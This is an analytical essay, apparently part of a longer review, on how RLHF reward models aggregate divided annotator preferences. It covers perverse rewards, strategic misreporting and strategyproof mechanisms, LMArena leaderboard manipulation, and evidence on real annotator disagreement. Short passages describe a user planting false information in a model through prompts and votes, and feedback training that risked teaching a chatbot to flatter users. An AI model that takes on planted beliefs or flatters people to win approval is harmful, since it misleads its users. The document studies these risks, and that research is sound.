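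In the tax example, the scaled weights are (0.32, 0.95) for group 1 and (−1, 0) for group 2. Their average, with the groups counted at 60% and 40%, is (−0.21, 0.57). Sourcing now counts heavily, and Z correctly beats Y. But the weight on support is negative, so X beats W although 60% of annotators prefer W. This is an example of another result in the paper, that the reward can conflict with a consistent majority even when comparisons are evenly spread. The outcome is not obviously bad, because group 1 gets what it prefers on sourcing, which it cares about more, and group 2 does on the tax.

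Developers would struggle to arrange such comparisons in practice because a language model's responses vary much more in some respects than in others, and an embedding can have thousands of dimensions. Hollender and Kraiczy present the result as a reason to study how developers select and weight comparisons, not as a finished method.

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the same comparisons but change how the reward is fitted to them. Their method adds a separate correction to the linear score of each response in the training data, and requires the corrected scores to respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. New responses have no corrections, so the method also penalizes the linear score for each of these preferences it violates. On a dataset of real people's preferences from a deliberation experiment, the resulting linear reward violated 16.12% fewer unanimous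 and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. The problem therefore occurs outside constructed examples, but most of the violations remained. Because the figure combines both kinds of preference, it does not show how often the reward contradicted all the annotators.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide the reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One part comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the model's representation distinguishes more of them. The other comes from votes that no single set of scores could reproduce, and it tends to grow because a finer representation exposes more conflicts. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot answers, the total loss from both parts was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

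The advantage of intermediate sizes presumably reflects limited data or imperfect training. A richer representation can produce any scores that a coarser one can, so with unlimited data and perfect fitting its total loss could never be higher. The rest of the argument holds, and it limits what a better reward model can achieve. A model with enough capacity would put Z above Y once annotators had compared them. But given the votes on A, B, C and D, it would still put C above A, because that ranking comes from the loss and the mix of opponents, which extra capacity does not change.

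## When annotators gain by misreporting

Annotators may have a reason to choose dishonestly if they care what the model will produce and know how developers use their choices. This problem is different from perverse rewards, which can arise even when everyone chooses honestly. A training procedure can also give annotators an incentive to lie even when honest choices would have led to a good policy.

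The dichotomy model can produce perverse rewards, but no annotator in it gains by lying. Suppose the reward model gives every response in a category the same score. When a member of group 1 picks a category 1 response from a mixed choice set, that category's score rises relative to category 2's, and so does its share of the output. Picking a category 2 response does the opposite. This is true whatever the other annotators do and however many responses the question offers. Best-of-four questions can make the reward favor the smaller group, but a member of group 1 still can't help category 1 by picking category 2 responses.

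Members of group 1 could still gain by coordinating. In the earlier example with two responses from category 1 and one from category 2, they split their votes and lose. Because they like the two category 1 responses equally, they could all agree to pick the shorter one without lying, and it would win with 60%.

### Voting down a compromise

A compromise response gives annotators a reason to lie. In the earlier example with four responses, 60% of annotators rank them A, C, D, B and the other 40% rank them B, C, D, A. When everyone is honest, C gets the highest reward, although A wins every head-to-head vote.

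Now suppose group 1 reports A, D, C, B instead. Only the votes between C and D change. D used to lose unanimously and now wins with 60%.

| Response | Average win rate, all honest | Average win rate, group 1 swaps C and D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 40% |
| C | 67% | 47% |
| D | 33% | 53% |

A comes first even though it gains no votes. If the base policy produces the four responses equally often and β is 0.1, A's share of the output rises from 10% to 87%. A takes the lead once more than a third of group 1 (20% of all annotators) make the swap.

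Siththaranjan and colleagues warned that ranking by average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count, can reward this kind of misreporting. Voters can manipulate the Borda count by ranking a strong rival to their favorite lower than they honestly would. Any non-random voting rule with three or more possible winners sometimes rewards lying, unless one voter always decides the result (the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem).

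Some kinds of feedback are easier to protect from misreporting. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example with numerical ratings, where an evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3. By reporting a lower number, the evaluator can pull the average down from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6.

### When the lie pays

Whether the swap helps group 1 depends on how strongly the policy concentrates on the response with the highest reward. Suppose group 1 values A at 1, C at 0.5, D at 0.4 and B at 0. The average value of the output to group 1 is then:

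| How the policy produces responses | All honest | Group 1 swaps C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, β = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Standard RLHF, β = 1 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Choosing between two random responses | 0.53 | 0.52 |

With β = 1, the lie raises A's share only from 31% to 33%. It also lowers C's share by 17 percentage points, and most of that goes to D, which group 1 likes less than C. A strong penalty for departing from the base policy therefore removes much of the incentive to lie.

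The last row describes a policy that sees two of the four responses at random and picks one with the probability that the reward model predicts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy of this kind gives each person the same average benefit as letting a randomly drawn annotator decide every question, provided the policy faces the same mix of questions as the annotators did. Under this policy, a vote for D over C makes D more common and C rarer, while A's total share stays at 30%.

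Training is strategyproof in this setting, meaning that no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. This result assumes that honest annotators always choose the option they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest annotators with a mild preference sometimes choose the other option, so each of them can gain by exaggerating by always choosing their favorite. The result also doesn't cover a policy that maximizes reward, as the first row of the table shows.

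Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that letting randomly chosen annotators decide can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total benefit. This happens when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. In four datasets of real human choices, including the Community Alignment data, they found that the loss was limited because preferences did not follow this pattern.

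Lying can also provoke retaliation. In the example at β = 0.1, group 2 prefers D to A, so its members could respond by swapping C and D as well. D would then beat C unanimously and make up 90% of the output, although every annotator prefers C to D. Group 1 would then gain by returning to honesty, since A comes first if only group 2 lies. Group 2 would then want to be honest too, which would put C first again and give group 1 the same reason to lie as before. If honesty and the swap are the only options, one group always has a reason to change.

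### The cost of strategyproof training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether any training method can remove these incentives. In its model, each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and an annotator misreports by choosing as if they had different weights. The goal of training is to maximize the average reward across annotators.

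Two existing methods for handling annotators with different preferences can be manipulated. One maximizes a cautious estimate of the average reward, and the other maximizes the reward of the worst-off annotator. In an example for the first method, one annotator cares only about feature 1 and another only about feature 2. Response a scores 0.5 on both features, while response b scores 0.75 on feature 1 and 0 on feature 2. If both annotators are honest, a wins with a total reward of 1 against 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, a's apparent total falls to 0.5 while b's stays at 0.75, so b wins. The first annotator's real reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other annotator's falls from 0.5 to 0.

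Their main theorem is that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of annotators. With ten annotators, that is 10%. In the worst case, each annotator has a different favorite worth 1, everyone shares a second choice worth almost 1, and all other responses are worth almost nothing to them. Always producing the shared second choice would give everyone almost 1. But by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to random rules, a strategyproof method must follow one annotator, choose between two fixed responses, or pick at random among such rules. Following one annotator gives that person 1 and the others almost nothing, so the average is about 1/k.

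The loss is smaller when annotators form two groups, because many people share each favorite. With groups of 60% and 40%, following a randomly drawn annotator gives 52% of people their favorite on average. A compromise that both groups value at nearly 1 would still do almost twice as well.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by adding assumptions. Their method fits a separate reward to each annotator and takes the median weight on each feature, with a margin for uncertainty. An annotator who wants a positive weight gains nothing by exaggerating it, because the median depends only on which annotators are above or below it. Estimation errors leave some room for manipulation, but the bound on what an annotator can gain by misreporting roughly halves when each annotator labels four times as many pairs.

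The guarantee requires a policy that can adjust each feature independently. A policy could not do this if the features simply identified A, B, C and D, because producing one response more often means producing the others less often.

The paper also claims that the policy approaches the best possible one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. The proof assumes that the median weight converges to the average weight in a large population, which is false for some divided populations. Suppose 60% of annotators place a weight of 1 on support for a tax, and 40% place a weight of −3 on it. The median is 1 and the average is −0.6. The method would favor articles supporting the tax no matter how many annotators took part, even though articles opposing it would have a higher average reward.

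### Charging annotators for their influence

Another approach is to penalize lying. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask annotators to report a probability for each answer instead of picking one. Each annotator wants the pooled probabilities to be close to their own true opinion.

In their example, one annotator gives the first of two answers 60%, and all the others give it 20%. The pooling rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With honest reports, the first answer gets one third. If the first annotator claims about 87% instead, the pooled figure rises to 60%, however many people disagree. This rule is unusually easy to exploit because one extreme report can override everyone else.

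The remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. Each annotator pays for the harm their report does to the others, measured by how much further it moves the pooled result from the others' reports. Park and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then every annotator's best strategy, and that the pooled result still minimizes the total distance from everyone's opinions. To collect the payments, they suggest that governments could tax annotators or companies could adjust their pay. The experiments in the main paper do not test the payment scheme.

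*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) applies payments to parties that each submit a whole reward model. In experiments with Meta's Llama-2 7B, the reward models measured qualities such as harmlessness and humor. Without payments, a party could benefit by misreporting its preferences. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers workers who give feedback repeatedly. It aims to give honest workers more influence or pay over time, while shrinking the average loss from imperfectly combining workers' feedback toward zero.

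Vickrey–Clarke–Groves-style charges protect against a single annotator who misreports, but not against a group that does so together. Suppose there are 100 annotators, and the mechanism selects the response with the highest total reported value. The 60 in group 1 value A at 1 and C at 0.5. The other 40 value A at 0, C at 0.9 and B at 1. If everyone reports truthfully, C wins with a total of 66 against 60 for A. If everyone in group 1 instead reports 0.3 for C, its total falls to 54 and A wins. No single annotator's report changes that result, so nobody pays a charge.

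### What a manipulator has to know

To vote down C, group 1 has to know that C is about to win and that it leads because it easily beats D. Its members also need to know roughly how group 2 ranks the responses and how strongly training will favor the highest reward. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* points out that voters may have less incentive to lie when they don't know other voters' preferences or the voting rule. But developers cannot count on annotators staying ignorant of these things.

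In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested a strategy that requires much less knowledge. They used over 100,000 human votes from LMArena, a website that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' comparisons. Their simulated manipulators voted for a target model whenever it appeared, and otherwise for the worse of the two models. With extra votes equal to about 10% of the dataset, this raised some models by up to 15 places. A slower method, which recalculated the scores before each vote, raised them by up to 20. Gains of two or three places often required extra votes equal to less than 2% of the dataset.

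The simple strategy can backfire when a large group uses it. If all of group 1 voted for A whenever it was an option and otherwise for the response they liked less, then B, the response they like least, would beat both C and D unanimously. B's average win rate would rise from 40% to 80%, putting it in first place.

LMArena users also have to work out which anonymous models they are comparing. Fleisig and colleagues identified open-weight models with a precision above 80%, and other models less reliably. Annotators who want to promote a political view have an easier task, because they can tell from the text which side each response takes.

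Someone who can choose the competitors can raise a target's rank without lying about any comparison. In the same study, adding up to ten copies of a carefully chosen model raised a target by as many as 15 places. In the four-response example, supporters of C could similarly help it by submitting more responses like D.

### Evidence from annotators and users

It is unclear how often paid annotators misreport strategically. Many may have little reason to, since they get paid regardless of what the model learns, and one person's choices rarely change the result. The incentive is stronger for an organized group or for people who will use the model themselves.

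Strategic choices would also be hard to recognize. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. They attribute such problems to people who have no settled opinion or who interpret the question differently, not to strategy. A consistency check would miss the swap of C and D because A, D, C, B is a consistent ranking.

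Strategic behavior is better documented among users of recommendation systems. In a laboratory experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that people behaved differently depending on what the researchers told them about the algorithm. They were trying to shape their own recommendations, though, while a dishonest annotator wants to influence what everyone gets. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) looked at attempts to influence other people's feeds. Of 100 people surveyed, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, for that purpose. The sample was small, but the behavior does not seem rare.

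Language models trained on user feedback can be manipulated in a similar way. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed in experiments that a single user, with only prompts and votes, could plant false information in a model for all its users. Payments would be hard to use here. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that even ordinary quality controls, such as contracts and test questions with known answers, are not feasible with anonymous users.

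Some developers already limit how much they rely on this feedback, for reasons unrelated to lying. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or saying good night. Training directly on these signals risked teaching the model to flatter people, so the developers used them only as extra scores when choosing among candidate responses.

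## How far real annotators split into such groups

The dichotomy model assumes that annotators form two groups, that no response suits both groups, that members of a group are indifferent between responses in their own category, and that annotators' choices reflect their real preferences. Real annotators depart from all four assumptions. Some departures only weaken the earlier results, while others change which response wins.

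### How often annotators disagree, and about what

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses, mostly to prompts from real users. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

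Most pairs are therefore far from an even split. If every pair divided the population 60/40, four annotators would disagree 84% of the time. Ignoring ties, a split of about 88/12 on every pair would produce a disagreement rate of 39%. On 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Those pairs come closest to the model's rewards of 1 and 0.

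The researchers also read samples of the divided pairs to see what people disagreed about. The table gives the main causes, and a pair can have more than one:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
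| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |

These figures are rough, because the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs independently. Still, length is the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. The Oppenheimer experiment, which simulated some annotators who prefer concise answers and others who prefer informative ones, therefore modeled a common kind of disagreement.

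Published data can make annotators look more united than they are. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement. Disagreement also stays hidden when annotators never see the responses they would disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset, found that the English answers of 21 language models matched the values of only 41% of the people they surveyed. They then tried to train models toward particular values, such as traditional or secular ones. The fine-tuned models beat the original model only about half the time when training used ordinary sampled responses, but roughly 70% to 90% of the time when it used responses generated to be diverse.

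### Preference or noise

Annotators who disagree only by mistake are one group. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 survey, separates random disagreement from systematic disagreement, and a model can learn only the systematic kind. Telling the two apart requires more than one judgment from the same annotator.

Some evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants rated up to four answers to each opening prompt on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues checked consistency using cases where participants had repeated themselves. In 20% of 683 cases, the same person gave nearly identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

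Annotators were more inconsistent in PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a prompt is. In 36% of 673 comparisons between similar prompts, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had scored an identical exchange inconsistently. They judged that the participant had no real opinion in 25 of them and had made up an opinion on the spot in 14. The researchers selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so the results don't show that most annotators lack opinions. A shift of 15 points on a slider may also leave a person's choice between two responses unchanged.

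The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, which is why removing inconsistent annotators changed 18.6% of the majority labels. Part of this difference could arise because someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to vary. But if permissive annotators really are less consistent, a quality filter removes more of them than of the stricter annotators, and it could change which group is larger.

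Other evidence points to real differences between people. PRISM participants often asked nearly the same question, and their preferences still differed. Seven religious and seven irreligious people, for example, all asked whether God exists.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labeled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on about half the posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, they agreed that the post was harmful but split between "hateful" and "offensive". Annotators also highlighted the words that led to their decision. In 58% of the pairs of annotators who labeled the same post differently, the words both highlighted made up more than half of the words either highlighted. These annotators seem to have relied on much the same words but applied different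 standards, although three annotators per post are too few to rule out mistakes.

Classifiers trained on these labels were right about 80% of the time on unanimous posts and 58% on disputed ones. On disputed posts, their predictions agreed with a minority annotator only about 30% of the time. Training on vote shares instead of majority labels made no significant difference. Part of the drop in accuracy would occur even with a perfect model of the population, because a panel of three drawn from a population split 60/40 sides with the larger group only 65% of the time.

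### A few groups or a spread of tastes

PRISM asked participants how important it was that a model reflect their values. The answers formed a single broad hump, with a mean of 54 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 26, whereas two camps should produce two peaks. Participants agreed much more about the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers, with means between 86 and 89.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also found a single peak when they surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses to each. One was a model's default response. For most prompts, the other three expressed one end of a value scale (such as traditional values), the opposite end, or a balance of the two. The researchers coded these three as 0, 1 and 0.5 and averaged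 each person's choices. The averages peaked near "balanced" and spread widely on both sides in all five countries. The countries looked alike, so nationality did not define the groups.

This is evidence against two fixed camps, but it is weaker than the sample size suggests because each person's average covers only about seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the three coded responses would have an expected average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so chance could explain part of the hump near the middle. Averaging can also hide real splits. If half of people want the traditional response to one prompt and a different half want it for the next, each prompt splits people evenly, but most people's averages stay near the middle.

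The dichotomy model assumes only that annotators split into two groups on the prompt in question. People who disagree about length may agree about politics. Four independent either-or preferences would produce 16 kinds of annotator, but only two groups on each preference. A single peak does make it less likely that the same people lose on every topic.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) tested how much individual differences matter in practice. After two years, 530 PRISM participants returned to compare four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and another had also learned a profile for each participant. People preferred both to a generic model, but the profiles added little. If people were sharply opposed across the board, the profiles should have helped much more. However, the median PRISM participant supplied only 19 comparisons,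 so the profiles may have been inaccurate. PRISM also limited answers to about 50 words, which left little room for disagreement about length, the most common kind.

### Overlapping categories and unequal near-duplicates

In the dichotomy model, a response that suits one group is worthless to the other. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on local issues. For each prompt, three people judged three responses and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses.

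That percentage follows almost entirely from how readily participants accepted responses, which they did 65% of the time. If each person had accepted each response independently with that probability, 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-approved responses. The 65% is still informative, because the researchers had asked the models for one response that agreed, one that disagreed and one that was balanced. The models didn't always do this, though, so someone who accepted two responses had not necessarily accepted opposite sides.

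A person who finds both sides of an argument acceptable may still prefer one and choose it every time. RLHF usually records only the choice, so the data doesn't distinguish this person from one who finds the other side worthless.

The data give less support to the assumption that annotators are indifferent between responses in the same category. The table of disagreements shows that annotators in MultiPref disagreed more often about which of two ways of refusing was better than about whether to refuse at all, so people who want a refusal evidently care how the model refuses.

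*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) analyzes 1.8 million votes comparing language models on LMArena. Voters declared a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. But when they did choose between related models, the results were more lopsided than a Bradley–Terry model predicts. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Differences seem to be easier to see when the answers are otherwise similar.

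Such preferences can help the majority win. In the earlier example with two category 1 responses and one category 2 response, group 1 wins if more than two thirds of its members agree on which of their own two responses is better. The 64.7% figure is just below that threshold, but it pools votes over many prompts. Voters might agree almost completely on each prompt, with the larger model giving the better answer on some and the worse answer on others.

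### The topics closest to a true split

People do split into groups over contested political questions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported special privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% favored equal treatment regardless of race and religion. But people who disagree about a policy may not want different kinds of answer. Many might prefer a fair account of both positions to an article arguing for their own side, in which case the categories the two groups prefer would overlap.

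The choice between refusing and complying fits the model better on any single prompt. Suppose each person has a limit for how dangerous a request can be before they want a refusal. A request above some people's limits and below others' divides them into a group that wants a refusal and a group that wants an answer. These limits can vary smoothly from person to person without forming clusters, as the labels in HateXplain suggest, and the size of each group changes from prompt to prompt. In PRISM, refusals lowered scores on average, so the group that wanted a refusal was probably often the smaller one.

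Unclear requests can divide annotators even more sharply. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database and another started behaving like one. Someone who reads the request one way would find the other response of little use. A clarifying question might suit both groups. These groups exist only for that prompt.

Length causes the most disputes, but it is a matter of degree. There is nearly always a medium answer between a concise one and a detailed one, so length resembles the coffee example, in which training can settle on a temperature that nobody likes best. Disagreements over factual errors fit the model of split groups least. Annotators who miss an error would presumably change their choice if someone pointed it out, so they don't disagree about what they want.

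### Whether AI judges respect IIA

Models now supply many preference labels, so the same questions apply to them. Bakshi and colleagues had eight models answer 200 prompts and asked four AI judges to choose the best answer from sets of two or three. Some sets of three contained answers from two related models and one unrelated model. In others, they replaced one of the related models' answers with an answer of similar strength from an unrelated model. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), this swap should not affect the odds of a judge choosing one of the two remaining answers over the other.

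Across all 138,400 judgments, having a relative in the set modestly raised the outsider's odds against the remaining related answer, by about 10% (0.10 in log-odds). An exact duplicate that split votes evenly with the original would have doubled those odds (0.69). The increase fell to about 3% when the researchers compared choices within each prompt, and the interval around that estimate included zero. Two of the four judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a clear shift. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for RLHF, because a reward model scores competing answers to the same prompt.

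Actual paraphrases behave more like the model's near-duplicates. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer reduced the correct answer's average probability only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas under IIA it would have fallen to about 49%. The paraphrase took nearly all its probability from the answer it reworded. However, the task was text classification, not preference judgments.

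Other violations of IIA don't involve similarity. In an example from *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a model answers a survey question about the importance of family. Removing the option "not at all important", which the model almost never chose, lowers "very important" from 84% to 75% and raises "not very important" from 7% to 15%. Older LLM judges also had circular preferences, which no set of scores can reproduce. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found them in GPT-4 Turbo, more often when the models it compared were close in quality.

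People don't clearly violate IIA in comparable data either. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the same effect of related answers in PRISM and found a clear shift for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

AI judges may hide divisions between people more often than they cause reversals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently picked a winner even where people disagreed. Asking a model to play different people helps only partly. When GPT-4o imitated each participant in PRISM-X, it recovered the overall ranking of the four models. But it predicted individual judgments much less well than people's own repeated judgments did, and its simulated users were far more alike than the real ones.

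### How much of the theory survives

Overlap and noise turn out to have the same effect on the reward. Suppose a share h of annotators have no preference between the categories, because they like both equally or because they answer at random. Among the others, a share p prefer category 1. From a mixed choice set, people with no preference pick category 1 as often as it appears, which is F(ζ) on average. Category 1's share of all choices is then

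(1 − h)p + hF(ζ)

This exceeds F(ζ) exactly when p does. The number of people who accept both categories therefore affects the size of the lead but not the threshold for a perverse reward.

The earlier case had groups of 60% and 40%, a base policy that produces category 1 in 80% of responses, and four responses per question. If half of all annotators have no preference, category 2's lead falls from 0.30 to 0.15. At β = 0.1, category 2 then makes up 53% of the output instead of 83%. The harm also shrinks if those annotators like both categories equally, because always producing category 1 satisfies 80% of people and always producing category 2 satisfies 70%.

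When annotators compare pairs of responses, the vote narrows to 55/45, but category 1, which the larger group prefers, still gets 97% of the output at β = 0.1. Real reward models may exaggerate this lead further. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models that scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's choice.

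Mild preferences do more to weaken the reversal. Suppose that m similar responses together attract as many votes as m^λ separate ones would. With λ = 0 they are complete substitutes, as in the dichotomy model, and with λ = 1 IIA holds. For a fixed set with m responses from category 1 and n from category 2, the fitted gap becomes

g = ln[p/(1 − p)] − (1 − λ) ln(m/n)

where p is now category 1's share of the vote in direct comparisons. The results for AI judges suggest a λ of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for answers from related models. At 0.85, a set with three responses from category 1 and one from category 2 produces a perverse reward only if the majority is smaller than 54%. In the dichotomy model, any majority below 75% is at risk. The reversal is therefore a danger mainly on topics where people would hardly ever choose the other side, since λ is then close to zero.

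Responses that suit both groups improve the outcome. For example, some people date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. An answer that explains both dates might please everyone equally. Group 1 would then pick it as often as one of its own favorites, and group 2 would pick it too. If all responses come from the same base policy, annotators would choose it more often than any response that suits only one group, and the reward model would score it highest whether annotators see two responses or ten. This is not guaranteed if both groups merely tolerate the answer.

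## Whether the groups can be recovered from the data

A developer who wants to serve both groups first has to find them. Preference datasets often omit who made each choice, and an annotator may contribute only one comparison. The developer may still be able to find the groups, but this depends largely on which questions the annotators answered, and collecting more answers to the wrong kind of question does not help.

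### Different populations, identical votes

Suppose annotators compare a category 1 response with a category 2 response, and 60% of the recorded choices favor category 1. At least three very different populations would produce this vote:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, switches | Would say "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm groups of 60% and 40% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
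| Everyone leans toward category 1 and picks it 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% want category 1, and 80% have no preference and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Ordinary preference data can't distinguish these populations, because the data contain only the 60% vote and the 48% disagreement between people, which are the same in every row. Yet developers should treat the populations differently. Firm groups need different answers for different people, but one answer suits everybody if they share a leaning. If most people are guessing, the developer may need to ask a better question.

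*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that this ambiguity is unavoidable when each annotator makes a single, anonymous choice between two responses. For any two populations that produce the same vote, every statistical test misidentifies at least one of them half the time or more. A 50/50 vote is the most ambiguous, because it can come from two strongly opposed groups or from a population in which nobody cares.

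Anonymous votes also don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income US students pay for college. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students lose advice they need to work out how to afford college.

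To put numbers on this, let 80% of the students have high incomes, and let each student's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that stronger preferences produce more consistent choices. High-income students pick the other content 68.5% of the time, which means they score it 0.78 higher. Low-income students pick it only 1% of the time, so they score it 4.60 lower. The other content wins 55% of all comparisons, and the standard fit gives it a lead of 0.20. Its true average lead is

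0.8 × 0.78 − 0.2 × 4.60 = −0.30

so the information about the grant has the higher average reward. Yet the vote would also be 55% if every student slightly preferred the other content, and then the standard fit would be correct. *The Sign Estimator*, a 2026 paper, describes the same distortion in general terms: the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

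Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover average rewards for every population from such data, even with unlimited comparisons and only two annotators and two responses. For example, the annotators might together choose response a 60% of the time because each scores it 0.41 higher than the other response, or because one scores it 10 higher and the other scores it 1.39 lower, for an average lead of 4.3. If the lead of 10 were 20 instead, the average would be 9.3, but the annotators would still choose response a 60% of the time. Any lead an algorithm reports will therefore be far too low for some population.

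These examples treat consistency as a measure of how strong a preference is, which is debatable. Someone may always choose the same way because of a difference that barely matters to them. In the dichotomy model everyone is perfectly consistent on mixed pairs, so even a complete record of each annotator's choices would reveal the groups but not how strongly either group holds its preference.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found that ranking by average win rate and ranking by average reward can favor different answers in real opinion data. A Pew Research Center survey asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated a reward for each of the four answers among Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and everyone else. Ranking by average win rate put the third answer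 first, although it was each group's second or third choice. Ranking by average reward put "not at all likely" first. The example does not show how common such conflicts are, because the researchers selected this question and their averages depend on a logit model within each group.

### Two answers from the same person

The table suggests a way to detect firm groups, which is to ask some annotators the same question twice. Saravanan and colleagues show that

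(chance that two people disagree) − (chance that one person switches) = τ/2

Here τ measures how much annotators differ in their lasting preferences. An annotator's leaning is the chance that they pick category 1 minus the chance that they pick category 2, and τ is the variance of this leaning across annotators. It is 0.96 for the two firm groups, 0.16 when 80% of annotators guess, and zero when all annotators have the same leaning.

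Asking annotators the same question repeatedly does not show whether they are indifferent. If every annotator switches answers half the time, they may have no preference, or they may have real preferences that change. A "no preference" option separates these cases but cannot detect lasting groups, so developers need both the option and repeated questions.

The test used synthetic data in which the right decision was either to treat disagreement as noise, to personalize, or to ask for more information. Each question had 512 ordinary choices, plus between 2 and 64 answers of each additional kind. A rule that used only the ordinary choices did about as well as guessing. Repeats alone could not identify the cases that needed more information, and the "no preference" option alone could not separate noise from groups. Only using both together reliably identified all three cases.

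Real datasets like MultiPref have far fewer answers to each question. At the settings of the simulation, the paper's general guarantee would require about 9,000 repeated answers to be 95% sure of the right decision on a single question, though the simulation suggests far fewer can be enough. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make a passing whim look like a firm preference.

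Developers need fewer answers per question if they assume that a person's answers to different questions are related. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. It proves that one comparison per annotator is enough to recover the average weights, given a large population and enough kinds of question. A developer can then use those weights to find the response with the highest average reward.

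This is consistent with the result of Procaccia and colleagues because Ge and colleagues scale every annotator's weights to the same overall size. That assumes everyone cares equally in total and differs only in what they care about. A low-income student might prefer a badly written answer that mentions the Pell Grant to a well-written one that does not. Enough such trade-offs would reveal a high weight on financial aid, but not whether one student cares more than another about everything.

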